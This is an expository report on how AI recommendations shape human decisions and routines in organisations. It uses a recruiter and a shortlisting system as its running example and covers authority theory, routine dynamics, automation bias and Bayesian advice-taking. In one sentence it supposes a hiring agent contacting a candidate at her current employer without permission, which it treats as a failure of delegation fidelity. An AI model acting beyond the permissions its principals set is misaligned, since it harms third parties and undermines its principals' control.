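# Joint human–AI agency in organisations: how AI recommendations shape later human decisions and routines

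## Decisions, authority and routines: the basic ideas

Organisations now use artificial intelligence (AI) to score loan applicants, rank job candidates, draft reports and propose courses of action, while a person makes or approves the final choice. In *Humans and Technology*, Murray, Rhymer and Sirmon (2021) use the term "conjoined agency" for the capacity to act that people and technology share in such work, and they distinguish four forms of it. Research on this subject draws on the economics of authority, the psychology of advice and the study of organisational routines.

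Hiring is a simple example. A company advertises a job and 200 people apply. An AI system scores the applications and sends a shortlist of ten to a recruiter, who reads them, picks one candidate and signs the offer. The 190 applicants who were not shortlisted get rejection letters without anyone at the company having read their applications.

The numbers are ordinary for 2026. Fortune (2026) reported around 254 applicants per advert on the hiring platform Greenhouse. Axios (2026), citing the recruiting firm Ashby, reported roughly 291 applications per hire, up from about 100 in early 2021. At three minutes per application, the reading time for one hire has risen from five hours to more than fourteen. Recruiters are turning to software in response. In LinkedIn research that HR Dive covered, 93% of the recruiting professionals surveyed planned to use more AI in 2026, including to evaluate candidates.

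In this report, a recommendation is any AI output that favours an option before a person decides, such as a score, a ranking, a shortlist, a draft or a piece of stated advice. A decision commits the organisation. The list of ten is therefore a recommendation, and the signed offer is a decision. But the company also chose to drop the other 190 applicants, and the recruiter gave real thought only to the choice among the ten. She could have overridden the system, meaning departed from its recommendation, by adding an eleventh applicant, but she would have had to start reading the other files to have a reason to do so.

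### Formal and real authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) define formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. All their examples involve people. Shareholders have limited control over their board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp proposals from the divisions below them.

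Information separates formal authority from real authority. A boss can always reverse a subordinate's proposal, but if she knows little about the alternatives, she would risk picking something worse, so she approves it. The subordinate then has real authority without any formal authority.

Aghion and Tirole turn this into a short model. A principal (the boss) and an agent (the subordinate) face several possible projects that look identical until someone investigates. The principal finds out what the projects are worth with probability $E$, at a cost in time and effort $g(E)$ that climbs ever more steeply as $E$ rises. The agent finds out with probability $e$. A principal who knows the projects picks her favourite, worth $B$ to her. A principal who does not know them accepts the agent's favourite, which is worth on average only a fraction $\alpha$ of $B$ to her, because the agent's interests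 differ somewhat from hers. If neither of them learns anything, no project goes ahead. Her expected payoff is

$$u_P = E\,B + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B - g(E).$$

The agent has real authority whenever he is informed and the principal is not, which happens with probability $(1-E)e$. As a hypothetical example, suppose the recruiter knows all the candidates well enough to choose unaided for one vacancy in ten, and the system produces a usable list for nine in ten. The system's ranking then determines which candidates are considered for 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of the vacancies, although the recruiter signs every decision.

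The model also yields the amount of checking that is worth the principal's while. She investigates up to the point where

$$(1-\alpha e)\,B = g'(E),$$

that is, where the gain from knowing a little more equals the cost of finding it out. With $\alpha$ and $e$ both at 0.9, the left side comes to $0.19B$. A good subordinate has cut the value of looking for herself to about a fifth of what it would be if she had nobody to rely on. Rubber-stamping is therefore no lapse in this model. A sensible and busy person does it, and the better the recommendations get, the more sensible it becomes.

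Aghion and Tirole point out that a principal who oversees too many activities loses effective control and ends up endorsing many projects that are poor from her point of view. Urgency and late involvement also weaken her control. Their example is the outside member of a thesis jury who gets involved only when the finished thesis arrives and by then usually has to accept it. The recruiter who first sees the applicants as a list of ten is in much the same position.

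This theory does not fully fit a shortlisting system. Aghion and Tirole's subordinate has interests of his own, such as perks or a better career, and works harder when the boss interferes less. The boss gets this extra initiative in return for losing control. A ranking system does not work harder when nobody checks it, so the company still saves the recruiter's hours but misses one of the main benefits of human delegation in the original theory. The fraction $\alpha$ also needs a new interpretation. For software, it measures how closely the scoring criterion matches what the company wants from a new employee. Whoever chose that criterion, perhaps a vendor or a personnel manager who set up the system three years ago and has since left, holds some of the real authority over the shortlist.

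The rules around a recommendation also change how much weight it has. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, imagine an AI system that recommends how to divide work among staff. Under one arrangement, staff can question the recommendations and a manager decides whether to adopt them. Under another, the recommendations become default assignments, and employees must justify departing from them. The same software has more influence when it sets the default.

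In the hiring example, this would be a rule that the recruiter must write a memo before she interviews anyone outside the ten. Aghion and Tirole analyse this type of arrangement between humans under the name "contingent delegation". The superior may still reverse the subordinate's decision, but doing so is a burden, so she does it only when accepting the decision would be worse for her. If the memo takes half a day to write, the recruiter will accept every shortlist that is only slightly wrong.

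We cannot infer a person's opinion of a system from her compliance with it. Yasseri and colleagues therefore distinguish trust (what people expect of a system's competence), reliance (whether they use its output) and authority (the decision rights and duty to comply that the organisation attaches to the output). One recruiter may distrust a ranking but follow it because the rules require her to, while another may think the ranking excellent but deny that it should settle any decision. Yasseri and colleagues add that an organisation's rules can give the outputs authority without the system holding authority as a human office-holder does, and that responsibility stays with the people and organisations who set up, run and oversee the arrangement.

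### Routines

Next month the recruiter will fill another post, and the system will send her another ten names. The hire is then part of a routine, which is a recognisable, repeated pattern of interdependent actions by several actors in an organisation.

Modern research on routines rests partly on studies of hiring. *Organizational Routines as a Source of Continuous Change* (Feldman, 2000) draws on four years of observing the student housing department of a large state university. In its hiring routine, people applied, staff screened and interviewed them, and the department then made offers or sent rejections. When Feldman arrived, applicants applied separately to each residence hall, and each hall did its own screening and interviewing, so one person might receive several offers. During her study, the department moved to a single application and central screening, followed by interviews in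 the halls and at most one offer. The routine was still recognisable as hiring and had the same steps, but the way people carried them out had changed considerably.

Feldman and Pentland (2003) named two aspects of a routine in *Reconceptualizing organizational routines as a source of flexibility and change*. The ostensive aspect is the routine's general form, "the abstract, generalized idea of the routine". The performative aspect consists of "specific actions, by specific people, in specific places and times". *What Is Routine Dynamics?*, by Feldman, Pentland and colleagues, quotes both definitions and compares the ostensive aspect with the colour blue. People know blue from the blue things they have seen, and they know what "hiring" is from the hirings they have taken part in. People need the general idea to recognise or repeat the pattern, but the routine happens only when they perform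 it. A written procedure is distinct from both aspects. It is an artefact that people may follow, bend or ignore, and researchers long confused it with the routine it describes.

For the recruiter, the general idea might be "we go through the applications, interview the best and choose one". A performance is this recruiter opening ten files on a Tuesday afternoon. An AI system can become part of the performances without changing the general idea, so people in the company still say they go through the applications long after they have stopped. Performances also shape the general idea, since it is made up of them. After recruiters have worked from lists of ten often enough, "hiring" may come to mean choosing from the list.

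Organisations have good reasons to rely on routines, and Feldman and colleagues trace these reasons through older research. Herbert Simon wrote in 1947 that routines develop to save time and attention. In 1958, James March and Simon described a routine as a learned response to a familiar stimulus, which removes the search for alternatives and simplifies the choice. Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter argued in 1982 that routines also serve as an organisation's memory, because repeating them preserves the knowledge of how to do things, and as a truce between people whose interests conflict. For example, a settled way of screening applicants keeps the sales manager and the personnel manager from fighting over every vacancy.

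The same features explain why repeated decisions matter more to an organisation than single ones. With one poor shortlist, the company loses one good candidate. If it fills fifty posts a year this way, it receives 10,000 applications and leaves 9,500 of them unread. Ten recruiters with different blind spots will partly make up for one another, but a single scoring rule undervalues the same qualities for all fifty posts, and over some years this will affect who works there. The effect may not be visible in any particular hire, because everyone shortlisted was a reasonable person to appoint.

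### What different kinds of AI contribute

So far the system has only ranked applications. "Analytic AI" is a common name for software that evaluates existing options. It might score the 200 applications, predict which candidates will stay, or flag a file as doubtful. The person using it supplies or inherits the options.

Generative AI produces new material. For the recruiter, it might write the job advert, condense each application into half a page, suggest interview questions or draft the note explaining why the chosen candidate was best. A draft counts as a recommendation here because it favours one way of putting things before anyone has settled on it. Its influence is harder to see than a score's. For example, a recruiter who reads a summary instead of the full application doesn't find out what was left out.

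Agentic AI pursues a goal through a series of steps, using other software. To fill a vacancy, such a system might search professional networks for candidates, write to them, book interviews and send rejections. It may complete some of these actions before a person reviews them. If the system sends 190 rejections on its own, the recruiter can no longer approve or override them, and the company has delegated those decisions to the system.

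These names describe what a system does in a given decision. One language model can fill all the roles, and real products mix them. According to Axios, about 63% of US applicants have had an interview with an AI system. Such a system may write its questions (generative), conduct the conversation (agentic) and score the answers (analytic).

### Too much reliance and too little

People can err by relying too much on a recommendation or by dismissing it. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) describe automation bias as "the tendency to over-rely on automated recommendations". Following earlier research on pilots, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) describe its two forms in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*: acting on a wrong prompt despite available contrary evidence, and failing to act because no prompt came.

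Algorithm aversion is the opposite error. MIT Sloan's *What is algorithmic aversion?* defines it as a conscious or unconscious reluctance to accept algorithmic recommendations. Jovchevski and colleagues describe people who discount, avoid or override an algorithm's advice after seeing it make mistakes, even when the algorithm demonstrably outperforms human judgement.

Either charge can be judged only against a standard of correctness, and hiring seldom has one. A pilot can check the autopilot's behaviour against the altimeter, but nobody will ever see how the 190 rejected applicants would have done in the job. If a recruiter always appoints the top name on the list, the reason may be automation bias, or the list may be good. In a survey cited by Axios, only 21% of recruiters were "very confident" that their systems were not weeding out qualified people.

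The recruiter's case raises three questions that apply wherever a person decides with an AI recommendation in hand:

1. Who shapes the decision? The recruiter has the formal authority, but the ranking, the people who configured it and the rules on overriding it all affect who gets the job.
2. How does one recommendation affect the choices that come after it? Once ten names are on the table, they set who is interviewed, whom each candidate is compared with and what the recruiter comes to regard as a strong field.
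3. What does repetition do to routines and to control? A recruiter on her first shortlist still remembers how to read 200 applications. It is less clear what she could do, or would think of doing, on her five-hundredth.

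## How a decision can be divided between people and technology

The recruiter and the ranking system share a decision in one of several possible ways. Murray, Rhymer and Sirmon classify these ways by who does protocol development and who does action selection. Protocol development means working out the rules or patterns for choosing a routine's actions. Action selection means choosing the particular action to take in a given case. In hiring, "prefer people who have already done a similar job" is part of a protocol, and inviting Ms Okafor to an interview on Thursday is an action.

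According to *Humans and Technology*, newer technologies differ from older ones because they can take over either kind of work, or both. Crossing the two gives four forms of conjoined agency:

| | People develop the protocol | Technology develops the protocol |
|---|---|---|
| **People select the action** | Assisting | Augmenting |
| **Technology selects the action** | Arresting | Automating |

In *Human augmentation, not replacement* (2022), Dégallier-Rochat, Kurpicz-Briki and colleagues, who study robots and AI at work, include an adapted version of this table. They describe protocol development as agency over how to do something and action selection as agency over what to do.

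A searchable database of applicants is an assisting technology. It saves the recruiter time, but she still thinks up the search terms, reads the results and decides whom to invite.

When technology is "arresting", people write a rule and the technology applies it without letting them intervene in individual cases. One example is the smart contract, which *The Law and Legality of Smart Contracts* defines as an agreement that a computer usually carries out automatically, "excising human discretion from contract execution". Suppose a company writes a contract that pays a supplier as soon as a scanner records a delivery. Once the contract is running, nobody can withhold payment if the boxes arrive wet. A hiring form that rejects everyone who ticks "no driving licence" works the same way.

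With augmenting technology, the system finds the pattern and a person acts on it. A model might learn from ten years of personnel records, without anyone writing the rule, which features of an application are associated with staying in the job. It then scores new applicants for the recruiter to choose from. Dégallier-Rochat and colleagues give the example of software that extracts the relevant information from thousands of pages, and a person then decides with the wider context in mind.

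If the same model also sends the invitations and rejections, it is an automating technology. People still chose to install it and set its goal, but they neither wrote nor applied the decision rule.

### What the division means for a routine

Murray and colleagues use the four forms to explain how a routine changes at a particular moment and how it responds to feedback over time. A hiring routine changes at a particular moment when a company hires differently this month than it did last month, and it responds to feedback when the company changes how it hires because its hires have turned out badly. The expectations set out here are inferences from the table, not Murray and colleagues' own propositions.

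With assisting technology, people determine both how the routine changes and how well it responds to feedback. The recruiter can drop her usual criteria because an unusual application caught her eye, so the routine can change at any moment. If she never hears how the new employees got on, a better search tool won't help her learn from those hires.

Arresting technology should keep a routine stable. Every case that meets the rule's condition gets the same treatment, and feedback changes nothing until someone rewrites the rule. Complaints may therefore build up for a year before a rewrite makes a large change overnight. Companies sometimes want this stability. For example, a supplier may agree to a lower price because no angry manager can delay the payment.

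An augmented routine can change through the model or through the recruiter who uses it. Engineers may retrain the model so that it favours applicants it would previously have ranked at the bottom, and the recruiter may choose differently even when the ranking stays the same. Feedback can also enter the routine through either one. But the two are connected if the engineers retrain the model on the recruiter's own selections. It will then adapt to her habits, and may not account for how well the new employees do their jobs.

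Automating technology should allow the change that is fastest and hardest to notice, because the system acts on new patterns without human involvement. The routine then responds only to the outcome the system measures. If that outcome is whether a new employee stays for a year, the system may get better at finding people who stay, regardless of how well they do the job.

All of this also depends on how often the protocol is revised, which the table leaves out. A model that engineers trained once and left running for three years belongs in the right-hand column because it found its own pattern, but it responds to feedback no better than a handwritten rule. A personnel manager who revises the driving-licence rule every Friday has a more responsive routine, even though that kind of technology is supposed to stop routines from changing. The form alone is therefore not enough to predict how a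 routine will develop.

### Where recommendations and shortlists belong

A system that recommends an option using criteria it learned from data is an augmenting technology if a person can still choose another option. A recruiter could see an identical score on screen from a system whose weights the personnel manager set by hand, with five points for a degree and three for a relevant certificate. That system is an assisting technology, because people developed the protocol.

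A shortlist is harder to place because it also removes options. Write $X$ for the set of all applicants and $S$ for the set that the system passes to the recruiter, who chooses an applicant $a$:

$$a \in S \subseteq X.$$

If $S = X$, the system has removed nobody and the recruiter selects the action. If $S$ contains one person, the system has in effect selected the action and the recruiter can only accept or refuse it. Our shortlist of ten from 200 applicants lies between these two cases. Shortlists therefore divide action selection by degree, although the table assigns it either to people or to technology.

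Counting the company's actions also shows the difficulty. It makes one offer and sends 199 rejections. The recruiter selects the offer and nine of the rejections, and the software selects the other 190. The technology therefore falls into different cells for different applicants. It is augmenting technology for the ten people on the list and automating technology for everyone else, or arresting technology if people wrote the scoring rule.

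The cut-off of ten is part of the protocol, and a person probably typed it into a settings page. Raising it to 40 would give much of the selection back to the recruiter, but at three minutes per application, she would spend an extra hour and a half on each vacancy.

The table also does not distinguish formal from real authority. If "people select the action" means only that a person has the right to choose, any system with an approve button qualifies, but many of these systems do not qualify if it means that a person effectively controls the choice. *Redefining intelligence*, which is about algorithms in public healthcare, cites research on predictive policing and criminal justice in which the people supervising AI systems often failed to scrutinise the algorithms and rarely exercised their own judgement. Those arrangements were formally augmenting, but many of them must have worked in practice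 like automation with a person formally approving the result.

Dégallier-Rochat and colleagues label both cells in the table's top row "empowerment" and both cells in the bottom row "mechanization". They acknowledge that workers may lose autonomy when they cannot contest a decision that no one can explain to them. But "empowerment" is too generous a label for a recruiter in the top row who has little power because she has to write a memo that takes half a day before she can look outside the list.

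Protocols and actions can also turn into each other. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) describes workflows in which a planning agent's output becomes the structure of other agents' tasks, and a reviewing agent's critique becomes a criterion for later decisions. Something similar could easily happen in the recruiter's office if she asked a language model for interview questions for one vacancy, saved them, and every interviewer in the company started using them. The model's writing of the questions would be an action, and her colleagues would make them a protocol by reusing them.

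### Classifications that add order, time and delegation

Yash Raj Shrestha, Shiko Ben-Menahem and Georg von Krogh (2019) classify decisions by the order in which people and AI contribute. An organisation can delegate a decision to AI entirely. Either AI or a person can narrow the options before the other chooses. The organisation can also combine separate human and AI judgements, for example by averaging two scores.

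The shortlist is a clear case of AI going first. Now reverse the order, so that the recruiter reads all 200 applications and passes her ten favourites to a model that picks the winner. In Murray and colleagues' table this is automating technology, because the system developed its own criteria and selected the final action. Yet the recruiter personally ruled out 190 people, which is far more of the work than she does under the "augmenting" arrangement. The table gives all the weight to whoever chooses last. Shrestha and colleagues' scheme keeps both steps in view, and it has room for averaged judgements, where neither party selects the action alone. (Which order produces better decisions is a separate question, for the discussion of remedies.)

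Sebastian Raisch and Sebastian Krakowski (2021) object to treating the categories as stable alternatives. They call it automation when machines take over a human task and augmentation when people work closely with machines on one. Their "automation–augmentation paradox" is that managers cannot keep the two separate, because over time each tends to lead to the other. Suppose the recruiter at first receives a ranking of all 200 applicants. After a year somebody notices that she has always chosen from the top ten, so the company hides the rest. The software hasn't changed, but most of the selection has moved from her to the system. It could move back to her if the job changed and the old ranking stopped making sense.

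Before the current systems existed, Paul Leonardi (2011) proposed an explanation for why people change this division, using a case of computer simulation in car design. He described human and material agencies as "imbricated", or interlocked like roof tiles, with each layer resting on those laid earlier. In his account, people change a technology when they feel that it constrains them, and change their routines when they see that it would let them do something new. A recruiter who is annoyed that the system ranks career changers too low would ask for different settings, while one who notices that she can now fill a post in two days might start advertising later.

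Leonardi's account explains changes that the two-by-two table can only record after they have happened, but it is limited to people who work with flexible routines and flexible technologies. A recruiter who uses an outside vendor's ranking product may feel constrained by it every week but be unable to change the product. She can change only her routine, perhaps by working around the software. Leonardi's 2025 work on "agency loops" turns to agentic AI and to how agency and responsibility circulate between people and systems. This fits the example of the language model's interview questions better than any fixed cell in the table does, because the recruiter's request shaped the output, which then shaped what her colleagues asked.

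Aaron Baird and Likoebe Maruping (2021) built their framework around delegation, meaning the transfer of rights and responsibilities for a task. In their account, systems can also delegate to people. For example, a screening system that cannot read an unusual application may pass it to the recruiter, giving her a task she did not ask for.

This direction has become more important as agents have gained independence. *Agent-initiated socio-technical reconfiguration* describes agents that keep a memory between sessions, use other software and start up on a schedule. Each time such an agent starts, it checks its surroundings and, if something needs doing, either acts or refers the matter to a person. Suppose a hiring agent of this type handles 180 applications itself and refers 20 to the recruiter. She chooses the action in every case she receives, so an observer at her desk would see augmenting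 technology but miss the agent's earlier choice about which cases to send her. Neither of the table's dimensions covers who decides when to involve a person.

Some recent theories focus on the terms of delegation. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) defines a delegated agent as one that acts for a principal within limits the principal has set. "Symbiotic" agency is the special case in which the agent stays continuously coupled to the principal. An autonomous agent pursues its own goals or ones that someone has fully transferred to it. *Reinterpreting agency theory in the era of artificial intelligence* introduces "delegation fidelity", the extent to which users think an AI system kept to the goals, constraints, permissions and remedies they authorised. A hiring agent could find an excellent candidate but still lack delegation fidelity if it contacted her at her current employer without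 permission. Murray and colleagues' table would show who chose to contact her, but not whether anyone had permitted it.

### New options and degrees of control

Someone has to come up with options before anyone can choose between them. Krakowski's employer, the Stockholm School of Economics, summarised his 2025 article on generative AI in *How generative AI is reshaping creativity and decision-making*. He argues that predictive AI optimises known solutions, while generative AI helps people explore new ones and can bring more varied perspectives into a decision when they use it properly.

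Krakowski's distinction reveals another gap in the table. A model that suggests splitting a vacancy into two part-time jobs adds an option the company had not considered, but it doesn't develop a rule for choosing applicants or select an applicant. Krakowski's claim is about what generative AI makes possible. People who receive such suggestions won't necessarily consider more options, since they might adopt the first decent draft and stop thinking. Experiments on drafts and later choices provide more direct evidence about this than any classification can.

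*Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) replaces the sharp boundary between human and machine choice with a five-level scale by Shao and colleagues, which runs from AI acting alone, through equal partnership, to complete human control. Of roughly 250,000 chatbot conversations, 72% were at the fourth level, where the person leads and the AI assists. Another 18.2% were at the two levels where the AI acts alone or with minimal human input, and these were concentrated in document generation. In nearly every category of task, the conversations ranged over the whole scale.

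The spread within categories is a reason for caution about classifying whole jobs or departments, since two people can use the same chatbot for the same kind of report and divide the work quite differently. The 72% figure is weaker evidence about organisational decisions because these users had chosen to open a chatbot, while the recruiter works with whatever her employer installed. A person can also lead a conversation throughout and then paste the answer into a report without checking it.

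*Dimensions of Human-Machine Combination* draws a longer list of eight distinctions from clinical decision-making, including who takes part, who controls whom, how far the tasks overlap, when each side contributes and how much their information overlaps. A simple table misses distinctions such as overlap in information. If the recruiter and the system both have only the application form, she has little basis for correcting the system. If she has also spoken to the applicants, she may have information that the system lacks, but the table puts both situations in the same cell.

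Eight dimensions with only two values each would already give 256 combinations, too many for a manager to use. Murray and colleagues' version is still a reasonable starting point because it separates making the rule from applying it. Anyone using it for a real system should also ask separately which options the system removes, when it involves a person and how often its rules change.

### Whether technology can have intentions

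Murray and colleagues define conjoined agency as a "shared capacity between humans and nonhumans to exercise intentionality", a phrase that Dégallier-Rochat and colleagues quote. The word "intentionality" is contentious because acting intentionally ordinarily means acting on purpose, and many scholars deny that a ranking system does anything on purpose.

*From service design thinking to the third generation of activity theory* explains that activity theory, a school of thought about how people use tools to reach their goals, treats intentionality as unique to humans and AI as a tool that mediates between people and those goals. On this view, a system that ranks applicants can sort them, but only the people using it have intentions.

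*Conceptualizing Agency* (2025) bases a different objection on the work of the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. People who act intentionally know why they are acting and can exchange reasons with others. The paper argues that AI systems cannot take part in this exchange. Language models can now write fluent explanations of their outputs, so the objection depends on a difference between producing an explanation and being answerable to another person for it. The two do differ, because a colleague who tells the recruiter why he rejected a candidate commits himself to that reason, and she can hold him to it later.

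*A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) describes a spectrum of scholarly views on what counts as an agent. On the most permissive view, an entity's behaviour is enough to make it one. Enactivists are at the restrictive end because they ground agency in the biological organisation of living things, which better software alone could not give a system.

Defenders of conjoined agency can take a position in between. *Extended Creativity* (2025) describes three levels of agency distinguished by Werner Rammert and Ingo Schulz-Schaeffer. Causal agency is the capacity to produce effects. Contingent agency is the ability to respond to context and choose among alternatives. Intentional agency is the capacity to act with purpose or reflection, which people often attribute to entities that may not possess it. Pacherie gives some support to this graded approach in *Agency*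 (2026), where she points out that philosophers who take human intentional action as their model find it hard to give a positive account of more elementary forms of agency.

Contingent agency is enough for most of what Murray and colleagues want to explain. Their account of routines requires only that some choices depend on patterns that no person wrote down, or on software that acts without waiting for a person. The routine then changes in the same way whether or not the software has purposes. Replacing every mention of machine intentionality with "the technology's output settles this choice" would leave the predictions for hiring unchanged.

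Even this weaker language fits the arresting cell badly. When a smart contract pays the supplier, the people who wrote it have already chosen what will happen in every case that meets the condition. The software makes no choice of its own and only prevents anyone from reversing their decision, so "arresting" is a good name, but "technology selects the action" is a rather misleading description. The intentionality objection is strongest for this cell, which has the simplest technology in the table.

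Changing the vocabulary also leaves open who is responsible. *Beyond Personhood* (Dai, 2024) contrasts a "mechanistic" view of agency, common in AI research, with a "volitional" one under which AI does not count as an ethical agent. Dai argues that for ethically significant behaviour, we should see AI as the outcome of political processes. A rejected applicant who hears only that "the system decided" has nobody to argue with. She has good reason to prefer Dai's approach, because she could then question the vendor that trained the model on the company's past hires and the personnel manager who approved a cut-off of ten.

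Other scholars locate agency differently. Van Rijmenam and Logue (2020), in *Revising the ‘science of the organisation’*, theorise AI agency and "actorhood" as subjects for organisation theory. Kuss and Meske (2025), in *From Entity to Relation*, examine the idea that agency arises in relations between people and technology and is not a property of either. This relational view fits the word "conjoined" well, but it fits the table less well, because the table assigns each kind of work to one side or the other. Defenders of the table can answer that an organisation still has to know where to intervene when something goes wrong, and that the relational view gives little help to a manager who must decide whether to retrain the model or the recruiter.

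### The train drivers

The other major objection is about power. Some research on "conjoined agency" presents employees as collaborating with smart machines, not as subordinate to them. In *Competing with smart machines*, Fisher and Fleming (2025) argue that this picture has a dark side, based on detailed qualitative research on drivers and managers in the UK's passenger railways.

Fisher and Fleming found that train drivers needed taxing levels of stamina to work successfully with algorithms and semi-automated train systems. Managers made this worse by threatening that driverless trains were imminent, which the researchers call an "ideology of automation". The drivers felt compelled to compete with these future robots, so they tried to perform like robots themselves and often failed. The researchers call this "human robotic mimesis".

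The finding about threats matters most for the theory. In the table, technology affects work by developing protocols or selecting actions. The driverless trains had not arrived, so they did neither, but they still changed how people worked because managers could talk about them. A company could put the same pressure on recruiters by remarking every few months that the ranking system will soon do the whole job. Some recruiters might then try to match its speed, which would leave them even less time to look beyond the shortlist.

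It is uncertain how far the findings extend to such offices. Driving a passenger train requires continuous attention, and a lapse can endanger lives, whereas a recruiter can pause between applications. The recruiter also approves recommendations, while a driver on a semi-automated train has to keep pace with a moving machine. A qualitative study of one occupation can show how the pressure works and how people experience it, but it cannot measure how common the pressure is or how much of the strain would remain if managers stopped making threats. To separate the effects of the technology from those of the threats, a researcher would need to compare drivers who use similar trains under different managers.

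Waardenburg, a researcher at ESSEC Business School, raises a related concern about other kinds of work. She uses qualitative research to discuss unexpected consequences of human–AI collaboration for workers' safety, and calls for more study of it in practice. Her argument makes it less likely that the railway is a complete exception, but it does not show that other workers experience the same mimesis.

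Defenders reply, first, that sharing the capacity to act never implied sharing it fairly. Conjoined agency, as Murray and colleagues define it, can exist between a machine and an exhausted person. They are right, so Fisher and Fleming's evidence counts more against an optimistic reading of the theory than against its definition.

The other reply, from Dégallier-Rochat and colleagues, is that the threat to people comes from how organisations introduce technology, not from the technology itself. They had already warned in 2022 that workers who must adapt to a machine's process may end up feeling mechanised. Fisher and Fleming could accept most of this, since managers' threats are part of how the railways introduced automation, and better management might remove them. But the reply also implies that two organisations could have the same technology in the same cell and treat their workers very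 differently.

Dégallier-Rochat and colleagues give the example of an AI system for managing workers, which may empower the manager who uses it while mechanising the workers. The manager reads its recommendation for next week's shifts and decides whether to accept it, so for her it is augmenting technology, but the employee only receives the resulting rota. The description "people select the action" fits this arrangement even though the employee has no part in the selection.

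## How a recommendation changes one person's judgement

A recruiter who is free to choose any candidate may still choose the one the system ranked first. To find out how much the system influenced her, we need to know what she would have decided without it. Psychologists who study advice often ask people for an estimate, show them someone else's, and then let them revise their own.

### The weight of advice

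The "weight of advice" measures how far a person moves towards the advice, as a share of the distance she could have moved:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final} - \text{initial}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial}}$$

Suppose the recruiter thinks a vacancy will take 100 days to fill. The system forecasts 140 days, and she settles on 130. The weight is (130 − 100) / (140 − 100), or 0.75, so she moved three quarters of the way to the system's forecast. The weight would be 0 if she had ignored the advice and 1 if she had adopted it outright.

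A high weight may be wise or foolish. If filling the post takes 135 days, listening to the system cut her error from 35 days to 5. If it takes 105 days, listening raised her error from 5 days to 25. The best weight depends on how accurate she and the system usually are. If both are right on average and their errors are unrelated, the weight that minimises her expected squared error is

$$w^* = \frac{\sigma_h^2}{\sigma_h^2 + \sigma_a^2},$$

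where $\sigma_h^2$ is the variance of her errors and $\sigma_a^2$ is the variance of the system's. A weight of 0.75 is therefore ideal when her error variance is three times the system's.

The formula divides by zero when the advice matches her initial estimate, so the measure can't capture the confidence she may well gain from the agreement. It also needs numerical estimates, but many decisions in organisations are choices between options. Researchers can still record these choices before and after the advice. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (2025), 50 US physicians watched a video of a patient with chest pain, proposed a plan, and could revise it after seeing AI advice. They deferred to the advice to some extent, and their accuracy rose from 47% to 65% when the patient was a white man and from 63% to 80% when the patient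 was a Black woman.

### What a recommendation should do to a belief

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which new evidence should change a belief. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{recommendation} \mid \text{suitable})}{P(\text{recommendation} \mid \text{unsuitable})}$$

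The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. Suppose the recruiter thinks an applicant has a 30% chance of doing well in the job, which makes the odds 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. The system recommends 80% of the applicants who would do well and 20% of those who would not, so its likelihood ratio is 4. Her new odds are 0.43 × 4, or about 1.71, which is a probability of about 63%.

If she interviews anyone whose chance is above 50%, this recommendation has changed her decision. The same recommendation would have raised an applicant from 10% to 31%, and she would still have rejected him. It would have raised an applicant from 60% to 86%, but she would have interviewed that applicant anyway. Advice is most likely to change a decision when the person was already close to undecided, so we can't infer how much beliefs changed from how much choices changed.

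### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying the odds by 4 is correct only if the recommendation adds something the recruiter has not already taken into account. Suppose she began at 30% and reached 63% by herself because the applicant did well on a work-sample test, a result to which she gives a likelihood ratio of 4. The system then recommends the applicant because of the same test result. If she treats the recommendation as new evidence, she multiplies the odds by 4 again and arrives at 87%. She should have stayed at 63%, since she has learned nothing new about the applicant.

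Write $D$ for the data that both of them have and $R$ for the recommendation. The full calculation is

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(D \mid \text{suitable})}{P(D \mid \text{unsuitable})} \times \frac{P(R \mid D, \text{suitable})}{P(R \mid D, \text{unsuitable})}.$$

If the system works out $R$ from $D$ alone, the same file produces the same recommendation whether or not the applicant would do well, so the last fraction is 1. The recruiter's judgement and the recommendation both rest on that file, so they amount to only one test, though she may feel that two judges have independently agreed. The mistake is easy to make because she usually doesn't know which parts of the file affected the score.

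An exception arises if the model has learned from ten years of personnel records that the test predicts performance much better than she supposed. Its recommendation is then evidence about what the test result means, even though the model has no other information about the applicant, and she should replace her likelihood ratio of 4 with a better one. To do this properly, she has to ask why the model produced that recommendation, and her answer depends on what she believes about the records.

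### How a correct prediction can make a decision worse

In *2-Step Agent*, Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues (2026) built a mathematical model of a person who learns from a prediction. Their main example is a doctor who sees a forecast of how long a cancer patient will live. The software bases the forecast on the patient's characteristics, but not on the planned treatment.

The doctor has not seen the training data. She first considers what past patients, past treatments and treatment effects could have produced this forecast, and updates her beliefs about all of them with Bayes' rule. She then uses the updated beliefs to estimate how much a treatment would help the new patient, and gives it if the expected benefit is above a threshold.

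The same forecast can justify opposite treatments. Suppose the software predicts that a patient will survive two months. If the past patients in its data received minimal treatment, aggressive treatment might extend this patient's life. If they had already received the most aggressive treatment, palliative care would at least avoid unnecessary suffering.

A simplified version of the simulation by Nyberg and colleagues shows how this can go wrong. In it, a patient who weighs 80 kilograms will live for four months, plus one month for every unit of chemotherapy. Similar patients in the past received 12 units on average, so the software correctly forecasts 16 months. The doctor has to choose between 10 and 20 units. The higher dose would add ten months, and she will give it only if she expects it to add more than five.

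The doctor starts with the right estimate of the drug's effect but isn't sure of it. She also wrongly believes, without any doubt, that past patients received 30 units. By her estimate, that dose should have given them 34 months, but the software forecasts 16. She concludes that 30 units added only 12 months, or 0.4 months per unit. Ten extra units now seem to add four months, so she gives the lower dose, although she would have given the higher one without the software. As a result, the patient can expect to live for 14 months instead of 24.

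The forecast and the doctor's reasoning were both sound. In this example, she makes the wrong choice only if she believes past doses were more than double the real figure. In the full simulations, Nyberg and colleagues changed one belief at a time. When the doctor was wrong only about how well the treatment worked, the prediction corrected her error and led to better outcomes, but when she was wrong about past treatment, decision support sometimes led to worse outcomes than no support. If the prediction model had the wrong mathematical form, even a moderately wrong belief about the patient population could do harm.

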